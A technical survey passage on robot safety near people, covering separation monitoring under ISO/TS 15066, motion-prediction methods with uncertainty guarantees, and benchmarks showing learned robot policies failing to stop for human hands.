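Parma and colleagues measured in simulation how much SSM slowed a robot arm. The arm repeated a pick-and-place task for 15,000 seconds near a simulated person whose movements came from recordings. With an ordinary SSM controller, it ran at 15% of its intended speed on average and completed 41 laps, about one every six minutes. With a controller that also predicted the closest approach from the person's acceleration, it completed 789 laps on the same recordings. However, it reached only 93% of the points on its route, compared with all of them under the ordinary controller.

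ISO/TS 15066 allows designers to use the person's measured speed in place of the constant. With the robot moving at 1 m/s, the required distance from someone standing still would shrink from 1.48 to 0.60 metres. But *S*ₕ depends on how the person moves over the next 0.55 seconds, and someone standing still can start walking within that time. A designer who uses the measured speed therefore has to either set a limit on how quickly that speed can change or predict it, and both options bring back some of the risk that the constant avoided.

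Robots sometimes stop needlessly for other machines. Himmelsbach and colleagues point out that common safety sensors can't tell a person from a driverless cart, so a robot slows down for a cart bringing it parts just as it would for a worker. They propose a shorter separation distance for machines, since a collision with a cart costs only money, and tested thermal cameras that could detect a person up to four metres away. But clothing and helmets weaken the heat signal. If the system misclassified a well-covered worker as a cart, it would apply the shorter distance to a person, and the robot would fail to stop when it should.

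Combining SSM with force limiting can also reduce the working time lost to safety stops. Bricher and Müller used neural networks to locate a person's body parts in camera images. When the person came too close, the robot kept working but slowed to a speed at which contact would stay within the force and pressure limits for the nearest body part. Because the robot no longer has to stop, the calculation doesn't need to include braking distance. In a screwdriving task, this shortened the work cycle by up to 15% compared with conventional safety technology. Bricher and Müller describe the work as a feasibility study, with few subjects and no certification. The system also depends on the network detecting the person, whereas a laser scanner reacts to any object.

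### Scanners, fields and ramps

Engineers do most of this arithmetic before a cell starts work. In the laser-scanner cells described in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, they apply the separation formula once, using the robot's highest operating speed, to set the radius of the inner protective field, and they place the warning field around it.

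When the nearest person is at a distance *d* between the end of the protective field (*d*₀) and the end of the warning field (*d*₁), the robot runs at (*d* − *d*₀) ÷ (*d*₁ − *d*₀) of its normal speed. Suppose the example arm's protective field ends at 1.48 metres and its warning field at 2.48 metres. The arm runs at half speed, or 0.5 m/s, when the nearest person is 1.98 metres away, and stops when someone is at 1.48 metres or closer.

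This is more cautious than the formula requires. The formula would permit the full 1 m/s at 1.98 metres and 0.36 m/s at 0.8 metres, where the cell stands still. The simplification is useful because safety assessors have to validate every field configuration before the cell goes into use, and they can understand a straight ramp easily. The need for validation is also why the fields normally stay fixed afterwards.

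The smallest permissible field doesn't always cause the least disruption, because the robot has to run more slowly or brake harder to stay within the formula, and a robot with a heavy load can't brake much harder. A larger field lets the robot move faster but extends into areas where people walk past on other business, and each of them triggers a stop and a restart. The best size depends on how many people pass by, which nobody knows when the cell is being planned.

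### Zones set from recorded positions

The paper on these cells is by Bajrami and colleagues at Fraunhofer IPA, a German research institute. They measured that traffic by recording a working cell for several shifts with a depth camera mounted in it. Software located 18 points on each person's body, projected the person's position onto the floor, and classified the person as working at the cell or just passing.

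They then replayed the recorded paths against candidate fields that all satisfied the separation formula, and counted the stops each would have caused. The recommended field is the one with the least total time lost to stops and reduced speed. Suppose the robot loses 20 seconds per stop. With a large field that causes 30 stops an hour, it loses 600 seconds. With a smaller field that causes 6, it loses 120 seconds to stops and perhaps 180 more because it moves more slowly, so the smaller field saves 300 seconds an hour.

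In the recordings, workers spent most of their time in a small area in front of the fixture and rarely entered much of the safety zone. In the one cell that Bajrami and colleagues describe in detail, the method reduced the protective distance from 1.744 to 1.435 metres, about 17%. The same change would lower the example arm's permitted speed from 1.21 to 0.96 m/s, so a smaller field is worthwhile only if it prevents enough stops to make up for the slower motion. Productivity rose by 9% on average across the two factory cells in the trial.

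The team acknowledges that two cells are too few to establish a typical gain, and confidentiality agreements prevented it from publishing the full data. Systems that resize their zones continuously have achieved larger gains. The team cites a 2022 laboratory controller by Scalera and colleagues that cut task time by up to 60.8% compared with fixed zones, but it had near-perfect information about the person's position, which is rarely available in a factory.

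The software uses intent, meaning whether someone was working at the cell or passing by, only to decide which field to recommend. A safety engineer reviews the recommendation, and the scanner still stops the robot for everyone who enters the field. If the software misclassifies people, the field may be less productive but will still satisfy the formula. The participating companies agreed to install the camera only because it had no influence on the robot.

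Even so, the team found no customers beyond those two companies. Firms worried about data protection and were reluctant to change a safety design that had already passed acceptance testing, since any change requires a new risk assessment. In a 2025 survey of German robot integrators that Bajrami and colleagues cite, 75% said safety standards limit what their robots can achieve, and they named ISO/TS 15066 more often than any other. Yet only 32% thought it worthwhile to reassess a cell already in operation. Many needless stops therefore probably persist, even where the standard would allow a better design, because removing them means reassessing one that is already approved.

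Bajrami and colleagues suggest using the method at the planning stage, so that no approved design has to be reopened. They expect that adjusting the fields while the robot is working would be much harder, because the camera and its software would then be part of the safety function and have to meet its reliability requirements.

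## Control that slows when a person's next move is uncertain

The separation formula treats everyone near the robot as if they were walking straight at it. A robot that forecasts people's movements can keep working while someone walks past, and slow down only when someone turns towards it. But these forecasts sometimes fail abruptly, so the robot must also keep estimating how reliable they are.

### Confidence in a forecast

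Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, worked out how to get that estimate from the person's own steps. In their example, a small drone crosses a room where someone is walking. The drone has a list of places the person may be heading for and assumes that people prefer the shortest way. Each possible step *u* gets a score *Q*(*u*), which is minus the length of the step, minus the distance still to go afterwards. The probability of the step is then:

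*P*(*u*) = exp(*βQ*(*u*)) ÷ Σ exp(*βQ*(*u*′))

The sum runs over all the steps the person could take. When *β* is large, the person almost always takes the most direct step. When it is close to zero, every direction is about equally likely. Researchers usually call *β* the person's rationality, but Fisac and colleagues treat it as the robot's confidence in its model. Someone who walks round a coffee spill is behaving quite rationally, and the robot's prediction is wrong because its map doesn't include the spill.

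In a small version of the calculation, the person's goal is four metres ahead, and they can take a one-metre step in any of four directions.

| Step | Score | Probability if *β* = 4 | Probability if *β* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead | −4 | 0.978 | 0.277 |
| Left (same for right) | −5.12 | 0.0109 | 0.248 |
| Back | −6 | 0.0003 | 0.227 |

The person has been walking straight, so the robot assigns a probability of 0.9 to *β* = 4 and 0.1 to *β* = 0.1. Then the person steps left. Bayes' rule multiplies each probability by the likelihood of that step under the corresponding *β*, which gives 0.9 × 0.0109 = 0.0098 and 0.1 × 0.248 = 0.0248. Dividing both by their sum gives 0.28 and 0.72, so a single sidestep has cut the robot's confidence in *β* = 4 from 90% to 28%. The chance that the next step goes anywhere but forward rises from 9% to 53%. If the person had stepped forward instead, confidence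 in *β* = 4 would have risen to 97%.

The robot predicts where the person could be several seconds ahead by applying the step probabilities repeatedly, which produces a cloud of possible positions. The cloud stays narrow while confidence is high and spreads in all directions when confidence is low. The planner rejects any point on its path where the chance of a collision exceeds 1%, so after the sidestep the drone swings wider or holds back. Fisac and colleagues used about ten values of *β*. They also gave older observations less weight, so that confidence recovers once the person walks directly again.

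The researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to simulated drones, comparing one that updated its confidence in its predictions with one whose confidence was always high and one whose confidence was always low. In an empty room with a known goal, all three did about equally well. When people had to avoid a spill that was missing from the map, the drone that updated its confidence generally kept further away from them than the other two did and also arrived sooner. When people walked to an unlisted goal, it kept about the same distance as the others but was several seconds faster. Constant low confidence gave no extra protection in any of the three settings, which is a good argument for adjusting a robot's caution to the situation.

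The drone flew at no more than 0.25 m/s, though, and the recorded people couldn't react to it. The 1% limit also applies to each moment separately. Ten moments with a risk of 0.9% each would all meet the limit, although the total risk would be 8.6% if the moments were independent. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate tends to underestimate the risk, and they rely on frequent replanning to correct it.

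### Worst-case regions and conformal regions

A robot can also plan around a region that is meant to contain the person. The worst-case version, a reachable set, covers everywhere the person could be if no part of their body moves faster than a stated limit. If that limit is 2.0 m/s, a hand could be anywhere within 80 centimetres of its current position after 0.4 seconds. Computing this set requires no data on how people behave, but the hand will occupy only a tiny part of it.

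Conformal prediction sets the size of the region from past forecasting errors. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2025) describe the calculation in *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation*. Given *n* past forecasts and a permitted failure rate *α*, the method sorts the errors from smallest to largest and takes the one ranked (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up. With 99 past forecasts and a failure rate of 5%, that is the 95th smallest error. If it is 12 centimetres, a ball of that radius around the next forecast will contain the hand with a probability of at least 95%.

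This guarantee holds for any forecasting model if the new case comes from the same mix of situations as the old ones. Strict guarantees need a lot of data. Guaranteeing a failure rate of at most one in 10,000 takes at least 9,999 past cases, and with exactly that many, the radius depends entirely on the case where the forecast was furthest off.

Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, compared both kinds of region on recordings of people moving. Their neural network used two seconds of movement from two cameras to forecast the positions of 13 joints over the next 0.4 seconds. It also estimated the uncertainty of its forecasts. The researchers divided each past error by this estimate before ranking it, so the regions grow when the estimated uncertainty is higher.

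*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes SARA shield, a safety program that uses the regions where a person might be. Before each movement, the program plans the braking manoeuvre that would follow. In this study, it allowed the movement only if the robot could stop without entering any of those regions. Otherwise the robot followed the last braking plan that had passed the check.

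| Region | Median volume (m³) | Joint positions outside it, per million | Dangerous failures per million hours (upper bound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case at 2.0 m/s | 0.686 | 5 | 0.16 |
| Conformal, set for each joint and moment | 0.090 | 160 | 0.95 |
| Conformal, one setting for the whole forecast | 0.413 | 1 | 0.02 |
| Network's own estimate, uncorrected | 0.011 | 6,800 | 16,100 |

The smallest conformal regions had less than a seventh of the worst-case volume, yet their rate of dangerous failures stayed below one per million hours, the limit for the reliability level that collaborative robots commonly have to meet. The network's uncorrected estimate was far too confident.

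The single-setting version may be the most useful for deliberate hesitation. Its regions were usually smaller than those of the worst-case version and missed fewer joints, but one in 20 exceeded 6.4 cubic metres, about twice the corresponding figure for the worst-case version. A robot using it would work freely most of the time and hold back sharply when the forecast was poor.

The figure of 0.95 is only just under the limit. It comes from a simulation in which the person was in the robot's path for 2.3 minutes an hour, and a person who spent ten times as long there would probably push it over. Thumm and colleagues note that certification requires more than a low failure rate, and that their system has no backup hardware.

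The guarantee also seems to fail easily. The researchers set the regions using one person's movements and tested them on another's, and there were 160 misses per million against a target of 100. They cite an earlier method that aimed to cover 95% of body positions but covered 79%, because its guarantee applied to a compressed description of the body and didn't carry over to actual space.

A robot can instead adjust its margin using its current prediction errors. Febbraro, Rollo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Prediction-Error-Tightened MPC for Socially Compliant Crowd Navigation*, using 300 pairs of simulated runs with a moving obstacle. Contact fell from 30 runs (10%) to 4 (1.33%), while the average journey took 0.68 seconds longer. That is a very good tradeoff, but the obstacle was generic, and four contacts in 300 runs is still far too many for a safety function.

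### A limit on how fast the margin can shrink

A control barrier function (CBF) lets a robot approach a safety limit but makes it slow down as it gets closer. Engineers define a quantity *h* that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the limit. At every control step, the robot may use only commands for which *h* falls no faster than *γh*, where *γ* is a constant. Parma and colleagues set *γ* to 9.65 per second in their main controller. A 10-centimetre margin can then shrink by at most 97 centimetres per second, a 1-centimetre margin by about 10, and a margin of zero not at all.

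Their *h* is the smallest gap that would occur if the arm started its stopping manoeuvre now, minus a fixed 25 centimetres. The controller forecasts this gap by treating the person's current acceleration as constant until the arm stops. Take the arm from the previous section, which moves at 1 m/s and needs 0.55 seconds to stop, and a person 1.48 metres away who is walking towards it at 1.6 m/s. If the person keeps a steady pace, the smallest gap is 25 centimetres and *h* is zero. If they are slowing by 2 m/s every second, the gap is 55 centimetres and *h* is 30 centimetres. If they are speeding up at that rate, the controller forecasts contact, so the arm should already have slowed down.

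Parma and colleagues built two controllers around this condition. Method I follows the planned movement as closely as the condition allows, with no limit on how far it may swerve. Method II can also slow down along its route, and it limits how far each joint may stray. If it can't find a safe command, it brakes as hard as it can. The table gives the full results of the 15,000-second simulations, including those for the two controllers from the previous section.

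| Controller | Laps completed | Route points reached | Mean speed factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SSM | 41 | 100% | 0.15 |
| Method I | 994 | 62.9% | Not applicable |
| Method II | 789 | 92.9% | 0.81 |

Method I's lap count makes it look better than it was, because the arm missed more than a third of its route points and swerved into the operator's workspace. On a real arm, Method I strayed from its path by 2.3 centimetres on average, and Method II by 1.1. A small detour is often useful because it lets the arm yield without stopping, but a person nearby has to be able to guess where the arm will go.

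The comparison can't show how much the acceleration measurement contributed, because the new controllers had several advantages over the ordinary one, which assumed an approach at 1.6 m/s and couldn't leave its path. The people were also recorded in advance, so they couldn't react to the arm. Someone working beside it might well step back when it swerved, or stop work to watch it.

### When every path looks unsafe

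Widening the regions where people are predicted to move protects them only while the robot still has a path. Suppose three people are walking abreast down a corridor four metres wide, towards a robot half a metre wide. If each person's predicted region is 60 centimetres across now and widens by 60 centimetres a second, the free width falls from 2.2 metres to 0.4 metres in one second. The robot then has no acceptable path, although the people would probably have let it through. Trautman and Krause described this as the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the robot* (2010).

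In *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) extended Fisac's method to several people and tested it on a real robot, with up to five people in a room of 9.6 by 5.4 metres. The predicted positions filled most of the free space, and the robot became too cautious. They addressed this by ruling out fast movement in the predictions for anyone the camera detected as standing still. This let the robot move more freely, but it removed protection from a person who suddenly sets off.

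Trautman (2013) showed in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* that a robot can freeze even if it knows exactly where everyone will walk, because a dense enough crowd leaves no gap. The robot may also take a wild detour instead of stopping. In one cafeteria run, the robot hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way.

People get through crowds because they make room for each other, and Trautman's solution builds this into the forecast. The robot starts with a separate forecast for each person and for itself. It then multiplies the probability of each combination of paths by a factor that is close to one if everyone stays well apart and much smaller if any two come close. In the most probable combinations, the people and the robot bend their paths to avoid each other. The robot follows its own path from the most probable combination.

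Trautman tested this in 488 runs at a Caltech dining hall during busy periods. In crowds of nearly one person per square metre, the robot performed about as well as one steered by a human operator. A planner that didn't expect cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. Planning without expecting cooperation can therefore be dangerous in a dense crowd, because the robot's evasive movements create new conflicts.

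But people don't always make room, and Trautman warns that a robot that assumes everyone will would be overaggressive and potentially dangerous. Under the joint model, the robot stops expecting cooperation as evidence against it builds up. But it gathers much of that evidence by moving closer to the person, so there may be little space left to act on the correction.

Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, measured how much room people make for a robot. At sites in Michigan and Toulouse, 80 people worked in pairs, building towers of blocks in a square 3.5 metres across while a robot drove between the tables. The researchers scored how much the robot and the people each contributed to avoiding collisions, with positive scores for steering away and negative ones for steering into a more direct collision.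 In Michigan, the robot scored 0.03 and the people −0.04. In Toulouse, the robot scored 0.18 and the people 0.02.

People reciprocated very little at either site, and in Michigan they were slightly uncooperative on average. The Michigan robot weighed 25 kilograms and the Toulouse robot 227, which may explain the difference, though the sites also differed in culture and the participants' ages. In Michigan, a planner built on the assumption that people would share the work equally had an average forecasting error of 1.51 metres, worse than assuming people would stand still. Neither of the two cooperative models tested clearly raised the team's productivity.

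A robot that ignored people did better on that measure than both of them, perhaps because people found it predictable and walked round it. Ignoring people was tolerable at a top speed of 0.3 m/s, but faster robots should not be designed this way. Stratton and colleagues also found that a smaller average forecasting error didn't reliably improve navigation. If the robot underestimates someone's speed, it may try to pass in front and block their way, while an error of the same size in another direction might do no harm.

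A robot can avoid some of this slowing by following people. In *HiCrowd* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the robot joins a group of pedestrians going its way. It froze less than the alternatives in tests with both recorded crowds and simulated people who reacted to it. Recorded people can't make room for a robot, so the method doesn't seem to depend on people yielding. It does need a suitable group to follow, so it doesn't apply to a robot arm at a table.

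### Where the guarantees fail

Every guarantee in this section depends on a recent measurement of the person, but forecasting takes time. The system built by Thumm and colleagues needed a median of 66 milliseconds per forecast, during which a hand moving at 2.0 m/s travels 13 centimetres. More than two-thirds of that time was spent checking whether the input was unlike the training data, as a safeguard against bad forecasts. Lu and colleagues could update a forecast about 125 times a second for one person, but only 11 times a second for five people on the real robot. At ten updates a second, a walking person and a robot approaching each other at ordinary speeds get 24 centimetres closer between forecasts.

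A constant delay is fairly easy to allow for by enlarging the regions, but sudden acceleration is harder. In the arm example, suppose the person is slowing by 2 m/s every second and the arm has used up its spare margin, so that *h* is zero. If the person now speeds up at the same rate, they will cover 60 centimetres more than forecast before the arm stops. That is more than the fixed margin of 25 centimetres, so braking alone won't prevent contact. Recalculating 500 times a second allows the arm to detect the change quickly, but it still needs time to stop.

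Parma and colleagues observed a milder form of this on their real arm. When the person moved quickly towards it, *h* sometimes fell below zero while the arm was still moving towards the person, and the arm reversed only afterwards. A CBF keeps *h* positive only while some command within the motors' limits can do so. A larger fixed margin would help, as they suggest, though it would also cause more needless stops. The failure rates in the conformal study don't cover very fast movements, because Thumm and colleagues removed test data in which any part of the body exceeded 2.0 m/s.

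The forecasting model can also be wrong about the situation. The conformal study assumed that exactly one person was present, so its failure rate doesn't cover cases where a second person walks in. When the input looks unusual, the system reuses an earlier forecast, which avoids interruptions, but the guarantee wasn't calibrated on reused forecasts. Lu and colleagues reported near-misses and attributed them to tracking errors and to people who didn't behave as the model assumed. They also noticed that people often adjusted their movements to the robot.

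That adjustment undermines conformal guarantees in particular. If the robot changes its plan, people move differently, and past forecasting errors are no longer a fair sample of future ones. Huang and colleagues therefore simulate how people would react to the current plan, measure the forecasting errors, reset the margins and plan again, repeating the cycle several times. They tested this only on simulated people, who all followed a standard rule for avoiding one another. If real people leave most of the avoiding to the robot, as they did in Michigan and Toulouse, margins set this way could be too small.

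A wrong forecast causes at worst a needless stop if forecasts can only slow the robot more than the separation formula requires, because the ordinary safety function still works. But nearly all the time saved in these studies comes from letting the robot move when the formula, which assumes a fixed walking speed, would have stopped it. A wrong forecast can then keep the robot moving when it should stop, so the whole forecasting system has to be as reliable as the scanner it replaces.

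## Why learned policies carry on when a person intervenes

Engineers can check how a robot uses an explicit forecast of where a person will be, but a learned policy usually doesn't make one. Any response to people it has learned is mixed into the same network that controls the arm. Several features of how engineers train and run these networks make the arm likely to keep reaching when a hand appears.

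### Recordings with nobody else present

Most demonstrations show a robot working alone, which Song and colleagues treat as the conventional baseline, and large-scale pretraining doesn't necessarily make up for the lack of demonstrations with people. In *Learning to Assist* (2026), researchers fine-tuned five copies of π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, on 20 to 100 demonstrations of a task shared with a person. With only 20, the policy handled the objects without error, but it needed more to learn the parts that involved the person. The researchers hypothesize that π0.5's pretraining included a lot of object handling but no collaboration, such as handing things over. They ran only five tests per copy, so the result is suggestive at best.

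### Chunks that run without a new image

A robot can't respond to new camera images partway through an action chunk, so the danger depends on how long the chunk lasts. In *Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation*, Bae, Han and colleagues (2026) used four VLAs to drive a mobile robot through simulated kitchens. The robot executed 20 actions a second and finished each chunk before the policy received another image. Two of the policies produced chunks of 16 actions, which lasted 0.8 seconds. If the arm at the table ran the same way at 0.5 m/s, it would move 40 centimetres during one of these chunks. The person's hand, moving at 1 m/s, would cover 80 centimetres, and safety standards assume that a hand moves twice that fast.

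As *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (2026) points out, executing fewer actions from each chunk shortens this blind period, but the network has to run more often and the robot has to switch more often between chunks that may not fit together smoothly. Bae and colleagues found another problem with a version of π0.5 whose published settings execute only the first 5 of 50 predicted actions. The chunks began with small movements of the robot's base and the larger ones came later, so the robot discarded most of the motion it needed. The researchers therefore ran all 50 actions, which lengthened the time between images from 0.25 to 2.5 seconds.

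### Delay between the camera and the motors

The network also needs time to process each image. Bae and colleagues measured a median of 451 milliseconds for one version of π0.5 to receive a request and return a chunk. If the robot computes the next chunk while executing the current one, it can take the length of a chunk plus this delay to respond to a hand that starts moving just after the camera takes an image. The table uses the same delay for every chunk length.

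| Actions per chunk | Duration | Hand and arm travel in one chunk | Hand and arm travel with the delay added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.8 s | 0.80 m and 0.40 m | 1.25 m and 0.63 m |
| 20 | 1.0 s | 1.00 m and 0.50 m | 1.45 m and 0.73 m |
| 50 | 2.5 s | 2.50 m and 1.25 m | 2.95 m and 1.48 m |

Even with the shortest chunks, the arm could finish its reach before the policy responded to the hand. A faster network would help only partly, because even with no delay, a 16-action chunk would leave the arm unresponsive for up to 0.8 seconds. *πR²* (2026) makes this criticism of a method that produces chunks sooner but bases every action in a chunk on a single observation.

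The paper's method updates the robot's joint readings at every control step and adds the slower camera information when it is ready. That should help when someone pushes the arm. A hand that hasn't touched the arm yet shows up only in the camera images, so the method probably helps less with hesitation.

*DREAM-Chunk* (Yeh, Mou and Gu, 2026) instead generates several candidate chunks, predicts what each would lead to, and keeps switching to the one whose prediction best matches what is happening. In simulated tests, this worked especially well when the demonstrations included corrections. But if no demonstration shows the arm waiting for a hand, the candidates are unlikely to include waiting.

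### An objective that rewards copying

The usual training method, behaviour cloning, adjusts the network until its movements match the recorded ones. In a simple version, training minimises the average squared difference between the two:

*L* = (1/*N*) Σ ‖*π*(*o*ᵢ) − *a*ᵢ‖²

Here *o*ᵢ is what the robot's sensors recorded at moment *i*, *a*ᵢ is the demonstrated movement and *π*(*o*ᵢ) is the movement the policy outputs. Newer policies such as π0, the predecessor of π0.5, use a more complicated formula, but they still learn to reproduce recorded movements.

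Suppose a data set has 1,000 recorded moments. In 990 of them the arm moves one centimetre, and in the other 10 it holds still because a hand is in the way. One policy moves the arm one centimetre every time, so its average squared error is 10 × 1² ÷ 1,000 = 0.01. Another policy holds still to within a millimetre when the hand is there, but it is a millimetre off in all 1,000 moments, so its average squared error is 0.1² = 0.01. The two policies therefore score equally well in training, although the first would hit the hand every time.

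No part of the formula measures whether the robot should move at all. It treats holding still as a movement of size zero, weighted only by how often it appears in the data. The formula also doesn't reward accurate estimates of uncertainty, which is the problem of calibration.

Copying can still teach a robot to avoid things if the demonstrations show it doing so. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Safety*, trained eight VLAs by behaviour cloning on 19,664 simulated demonstrations in which the robot worked around obstacles and people without a collision. When the researchers removed the obstacles from one set of tests, π0.5 went straight to its target, so it had not just memorised the detours. A copy of π0.5 trained by the same method on demonstrations without obstacles collided in 60% of its safety tests, and another VLA trained that way collided in 64%.

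### HARP-Bench and the four ways a person can intervene

HARP-Bench, Zhou and colleagues' simulated test of 37 tasks, distinguishes four kinds of human activity. In *cueing*, the person's behaviour, such as carrying a plate towards a closed microwave, indicates what the robot should do. In *contribution*, the person does part of the job, such as putting one of two shoes in a box. In *interruption*, the person picks up an object the robot is about to use, and the robot has to wait or do something else until the object is back. In *co-presence*, the person does unrelated work nearby.

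Zhou and colleagues trained four policies on 300 demonstrations per task and tested each in 100 new episodes per task. Two of the policies, ACT and Diffusion Policy, are imitation policies without large-scale pretraining, and the other two, π0 and the smaller SmolVLA, are VLAs. Any collision with the person made the episode a failure. The table also gives results for the two hand-written controllers from the first section, one of which received information about what the person was doing.

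| Controller or policy | Cueing | Contribution | Interruption | Co-presence | All tasks | Episodes with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller with information about the person | 99% | 99% | 100% | 98% | 99% | 0% |
| Controller without it | 38% | 54% | 0% | 97% | 48% | 29.9% |
| π0 | 16% | 16% | 9% | 31% | 19% | 20.7% |
| ACT | 11% | 4% | 9% | 18% | 10% | 10.2% |
| Diffusion Policy | 17% | 4% | 6% | 13% | 9% | 17.4% |
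| SmolVLA | 11% | 1% | 3% | 9% | 6% | 21.4% |

The interruption tasks are the closest to the scene with the cup. The controller without information about the person succeeded in 97% of the co-presence tasks, so it could clearly handle the objects. But when the person picked one up, the controller failed almost every time because it could not detect that it should wait.

The learned policies had the person in their camera images, but they had trouble with the objects too. π0 failed more than two-thirds of the co-presence tasks, in which the person's activity didn't change the goal. The best evidence that people caused additional difficulty comes from tasks π0 could already do well, such as stacking three bowls. It succeeded in 93% of episodes when the person was busy with something else, 32% when the person picked up one of the bowls, and 2% when the person stacked one of them. This pattern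 doesn't hold everywhere, since ACT put food in a skillet about equally often with and without an interruption (51% and 49%).

ACT succeeded and collided about half as often as π0, and its average closest distance to the person was 13.3 centimetres, against 9.5 for π0. A policy that gets little done may spend less time near people, which can lower its collision rate. But that can't be the whole explanation, because SmolVLA had the lowest success rate and the most collisions of the four policies. A developer who chose by success rate alone would have picked a policy that hit the person in a fifth of all episodes.

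Zhou and colleagues attribute 60–66% of the learned policies' failures to handling objects or recovering after the person changed something, and 22–27% to collisions. The rest were errors about intent, such as choosing the wrong object or ignoring a cue. The first category is too broad to show how many failures came from ordinary clumsiness. The collision range also doesn't seem to fit ACT, which collided in 10.2% of episodes, because those collisions can account for at most about 11% of its failures.

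Including people in the training data helped only a little. In a separate experiment on 25 tasks, Zhou and colleagues trained ACT either on demonstrations without a person or on the same number of demonstrations with one. The policy trained without a person succeeded in 42% of episodes when the robot was alone but only 10% when a person was involved. Training with a person raised the 10% to 15% and barely changed the success rate when the robot was alone. Success improved least when a person interrupted the robot, from 5% to 8%. The lack of people in the demonstrations therefore explains only a small part of the gap at this scale of training.

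### Tasks that succeed unsafely

Counting only completed tasks would hide many of these failures. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFESTAGE*, measured how often a robot finishes its task while breaking a safety requirement. Their benchmark has 97 simulated tasks whose hazards involve objects, not people. In one task, the robot has to move a coffee can onto a plate, but a bottle is standing on the can. A robot that simply moves the can completes the task and knocks the bottle over.

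Luo and colleagues tested four policies, including π0.5, with 30 runs per task for each policy and form of instruction. With ordinary instructions, the robots completed 33.7% of runs, but only 9.8% were both complete and safe, so about 71% of the completed runs broke the safety requirement. The robots did worst when they had to deal with a hazard before touching the target, as with the bottle. They broke the requirement in 92% of those runs, compared with 68% when the danger lay in the movement itself. The automatic checks seem reliable, since human reviewers who watched 240 recordings agreed with about 96% of the violations the checks reported.

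Adding a warning such as "watch out for people" to the instruction is not a dependable way to make an arm pause. A general request to work safely raised the share of safe successes only from 9.8% to 10.1%. Naming the specific hazard, for example by telling the robot not to move the can until the bottle was somewhere safe, lowered it to 5.9%. Fewer runs ended unsafely after the task was done, but violations during movement rose from 68% to 78%. These longer instructions may have disrupted the policy without making it more careful because they looked unlike the ones in the training data.

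LIBERO-Safety does include people, and some of its results are much better. In one group of tests, the robot works with a simulated person, and in another, it has to avoid a hand holding an object. The table shows how often four of the policies completed the task without breaking a safety rule.

| Test | π0.5 | GR00T N1.6 | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working with a person, standard conditions | 84.7% | 74.7% | 68.0% | 26.0% |
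| Person and objects in changed positions | 88.7% | 85.3% | 80.0% | 30.0% |
| Reworded instructions | 83.3% | 73.3% | 68.7% | 20.7% |
| Avoiding a hand that stays still | 55.3% | 50.7% | 61.3% | 3.3% |
| Avoiding a moving hand | 58.7% | 54.7% | 50.7% | 4.7% |
| Avoiding an unfamiliar hand and object | 51.3% | 50.0% | 42.7% | 0.7% |

The high scores for working with a person aren't evidence that π0.5 can cope with an intervention, because the training data covered the first two versions of these tests and the third changed only the wording of the instruction. In the avoidance tests, the moving hand followed a preset line or circle whatever the robot did, unlike a person who suddenly decides to take the cup. The preset path may be why the moving hand was hardly more difficult than a still one for most of the policies.

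In these tests, π0.5 collided in 10% of runs with unfamiliar hands, and about 39% failed without a collision. When Cui and colleagues examined failed runs across the benchmark, they often found that the robot had halted too cautiously or swung back and forth until time ran out. A learned policy may therefore carry on towards one hand and stop needlessly in front of another.

### Noticing, understanding and acting

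When a robot arm fails to stop for a person's hand, the policy's network may not represent the hand at all. It may represent the hand but not what the person is doing, such as taking a cup rather than passing by. Or it may represent both without this changing the arm's movement. A better camera would help only with the first failure, and more varied demonstrations of people might help with the second. Fixing the third requires a better connection between what the network represents and what the robot does.

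Bae and colleagues tried to tell these failures apart. In their benchmark of 625 simulated trips through a kitchen, they kept the route the same and changed only the obstacle, which could be a living thing such as a baby or a dog, something fragile such as a vase, or something robust such as a bin. A careful robot should give living things the most room and pass them most slowly. The researchers scored this ordering from −1 (reversed) to 1 (perfect), with 0 for a robot that treats everything alike. All four VLAs scored close to zero across all trips. They hit an obstacle in 42–59% of the trips in which they reached the goal.

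The cameras rarely missed the obstacle. In 65 trips where the VLA GR00T N1.5 hit something, the researchers reconstructed the last images it had received before contact, and the obstacle was visible in 64. They also trained a separate classifier to identify the obstacle from the information that reached the part of the network that generates movements. With 18 types of obstacle, the classifier was right 62% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. So at least some information about the obstacle reached that part of the network, although this doesn't prove the policy used it.

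Bae and colleagues tested the understanding of GR00T's language-model backbone by turning it back into a model that could answer in words and prompting it for how much room to leave and how fast to go. Its answers scored 0.57, while the policy's driving scored −0.05 across all trips. The answers recommended slowing to 71% of normal speed for living things and 80% for everything else, but they showed incomplete understanding by leaving less room for fragile objects than for robust ones. The test may also overstate the policy's understanding, because GR00T keeps only the first 12 layers of its language model. The researchers had to add 16 layers from a public model to get answers, and some of the ranking may come from those.

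Instructions to be careful didn't fix the problem. Bae and colleagues tested several on a version of π0.5. When told only where to go, the robot reached its goal without a collision in 38.7% of trips. The rate was 38.2% when the instruction named the obstacle, as in "avoid the baby", 35.7% with an added warning to be very careful, and 34.7% when the robot was told to slow down and keep its distance. The caution score stayed close to zero throughout.

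A different kind of robot program shows how a model's sound judgement can fail to affect the robot's movement. A language model wrote code that set a clearance and a speed for each obstacle, and a conventional planner carried it out. When Bae and colleagues asked one model only for these numbers, its ranking was nearly perfect, at 0.98. When it had to write the navigation program at the same time, the score fell to 0.45, and the reduced speeds never took effect in any trip. In about two-thirds of cases, the program attached the slow zone to the wrong object. In most of the others, the zone was smaller than the clearance, so a robot that kept 40 centimetres away would slow down only within 30. When the model chose the clearance first, then the slow zone, and then wrote the program, the reduced speeds took effect in 59% of trips.

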